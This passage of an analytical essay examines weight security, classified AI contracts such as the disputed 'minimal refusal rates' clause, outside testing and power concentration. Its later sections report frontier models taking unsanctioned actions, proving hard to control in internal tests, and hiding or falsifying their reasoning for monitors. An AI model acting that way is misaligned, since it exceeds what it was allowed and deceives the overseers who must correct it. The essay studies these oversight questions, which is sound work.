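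The Pentagon evidently wanted this, but whether OpenAI agreed to it is disputed. OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the two sides agreed to it. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A separate document, which both parties signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the signed version contained the clause. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to look into it.

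OpenAI's account is plausible because successive drafts of a contract can have the same label, but only the release of the signed text would settle whether it is true.

The request may be legitimate. A military analyst who asks about an enemy's chemical weapons needs an answer that a developer might reasonably refuse to give the public, and Anthropic had already trained Claude Gov to refuse less often. Commercial customers apply similar pressure. Axios reports that Anthropic was loosening some safeguards on Mythos and Fable after customers complained about how often the models refused.

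In classified use, fewer people can find out what the model no longer refuses. A commercial customer who gets a dangerous answer may publish it, and outside researchers regularly test public models. If a classified model helps someone plan an unlawful operation, the only people who know may be those who ordered it and colleagues who would break the law by telling a reporter. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" also covers both mistaken refusals, which a developer should want to reduce, and correct ones.

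OpenAI gave its most detailed reply to such concerns in late February, when it announced its classified agreement and before the document became public. It said that it kept full control over its safeguards, would not supply models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training, and would not remove key technical safeguards to improve its models' performance on national security work. It also said that other AI companies had reduced or removed their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI added that its cleared safety researchers would stay involved and help improve the system.

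These terms are safer than handing over a model and trusting the customer, but they have limits. The agreement allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and critics cited by Axios say this leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's remedy for a violation is to end the contract, which would hurt both sides, and the company must first detect the violation. The public also has only OpenAI's account of how the safeguards work in practice. The statement concerns the late February agreement, so it does not show what OpenAI had accepted three weeks earlier.

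### Who may study the models

Clearance rules exclude many of the people who might find a model's faults. Many frontier AI researchers are not US citizens and could not easily get a security clearance, and there is no reason to think safety researchers are very different. Researchers without a clearance can still study the developer's commercial models, but not a special government version on a classified network or how people use it there.

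The government can extend such limits to the developer's own offices, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. A rule like that would keep foreign spies away from the models but would also remove some of the people best able to notice a model misbehaving.

OpenAI's cleared safety researchers can provide some oversight because they know the model well and can see what outsiders can't. But the company employs them and the government can revoke their clearances, so they are poorly placed to object publicly if either ignores a warning.

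Independent testers would be better placed, but they struggle to get access. RUSI points out that evaluators will need deeper access as models become more capable, but nobody has agreed how much is enough. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US systems were secure, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Weaknesses in US systems should arguably be fixed before more people can use a model that exploits them. But British government testers had caught both companies' models taking unsanctioned actions in July, so delaying their access could mean finding such behavior later.

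A developer can allow outside testing and still keep its model weights secure. Most testers need to send a model many questions and see its answers, sometimes with its safeguards off, and they can do this without a copy of the weights. METR acknowledges that openness sometimes reduces security, but a developer can report test results and incidents without describing its defenses. Outside testing conflicts mainly with secrecy rules that also cover the results.

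### Control in a few hands

If security succeeds, the developer and its government keep control of the weights. Whether that is good depends on how they use them. A small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could gain great military or political power, and Jordan's worry about domination applies to allies and citizens as well as rivals.

RUSI describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. Governments treat access to AI as a national security matter, a small circle of officials decides who gets it, and the usual public debate does not take place. A June 2026 executive order, for example, invites developers to give the US government an early look at models above a capability threshold, but the threshold is classified. The EU also lets its regulators examine models, but under published law.

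RUSI is most concerned that governments will shape what the companies offer, because each company negotiates alone and has little power to refuse. A common public standard would give the companies something to cite when they resist a demand. Early government access can also help a company win contracts, which gives it a commercial reason to cooperate.

Large developers may gain at the expense of small ones. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview of its testing framework. Fortune reports that critics worry private rules could determine who gets a head start. A demanding security standard could have a similar effect, since only a rich company can afford shielded buildings and a large vetted staff.

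The strongest reply is that weak security would not distribute power fairly either, because the models would go to whoever is best at stealing them, mostly large states and organized criminals. The Apollo researcher also argues that fewer holders are better if some holders might cause a catastrophe. Both points support strong weight security, but neither justifies letting the remaining holders operate without oversight from courts, legislators and independent testers.

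### Keeping the strongest models for internal use

In late 2026 some people at the leading developers began to consider not releasing their strongest models at all. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

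A middle position is to use the best models only inside the company. One version would still let the public benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. This already happens to some extent. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it used heavily for coding, longer independent tasks and generating data, and had no plans to release externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release, so this was not a decision to withhold a finished product on safety grounds.

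Weight security matters more for a model available only on classified systems. Outsiders can't misuse it through a customer account or easily train another model to imitate its answers, so theft is one of the few ways they can get its abilities. A foreign state would therefore have more reason to steal the weights.

A model kept internal would still work on the company's code and research, where a misaligned model could do the most damage. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Others said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even to its own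 disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Keeping a model internal also removes the scrutiny that comes with a release. Customers do not discover its faults, outside researchers cannot test it without an invitation, and the public may not know that it exists. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety. If the company then offered the model only to the government, for classified work, almost nobody outside the company and the government could examine it.

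### When the balance is favorable

Better weight security probably makes AI safer on the whole, mainly because it limits how many unguarded copies exist. The case for getting that security through classified customers is weaker, because those customers also bring secrecy and make demands on the model. The benefits of this route outweigh the drawbacks only under certain conditions.

For security to make AI safer, the developer has to spend the time it protects on safety work. Good intentions are not enough to ensure this. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. A law could require tests and safeguards before a developer trains or uses a more dangerous model, and apply to all domestic rivals so that none loses customers by complying. The developer also has to guard its research ideas and limit distillation of its models,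 or its lead may be too short to use.

Someone other than the customer has to see how a classified model behaves. Safety researchers with security clearances can do this if they are able to read the monitoring records, stop a deployment, and report problems to an inspector general or a committee of Congress without risking their jobs. Any version that refuses fewer requests than the public model should go through the same safety tests, and the developer should publish which kinds of requests it handles differently, even if the details stay secret.

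Security rules also have to restrict copying the weights much more than studying the model. Researchers without clearances, including foreign ones, could then keep testing the developer's models through controlled access, and foreign inspectors could check compliance with an agreement without entering a room that holds intelligence reports.

Few of these conditions held in December 2026. OpenAI's agreement provides for some oversight from inside, but the public can't verify it, and no federal law requires a developer to use a lead for safety work. A developer could get security help through the government's voluntary partnerships without taking on a classified customer, which would avoid the pressure over refusals and much of the secrecy.
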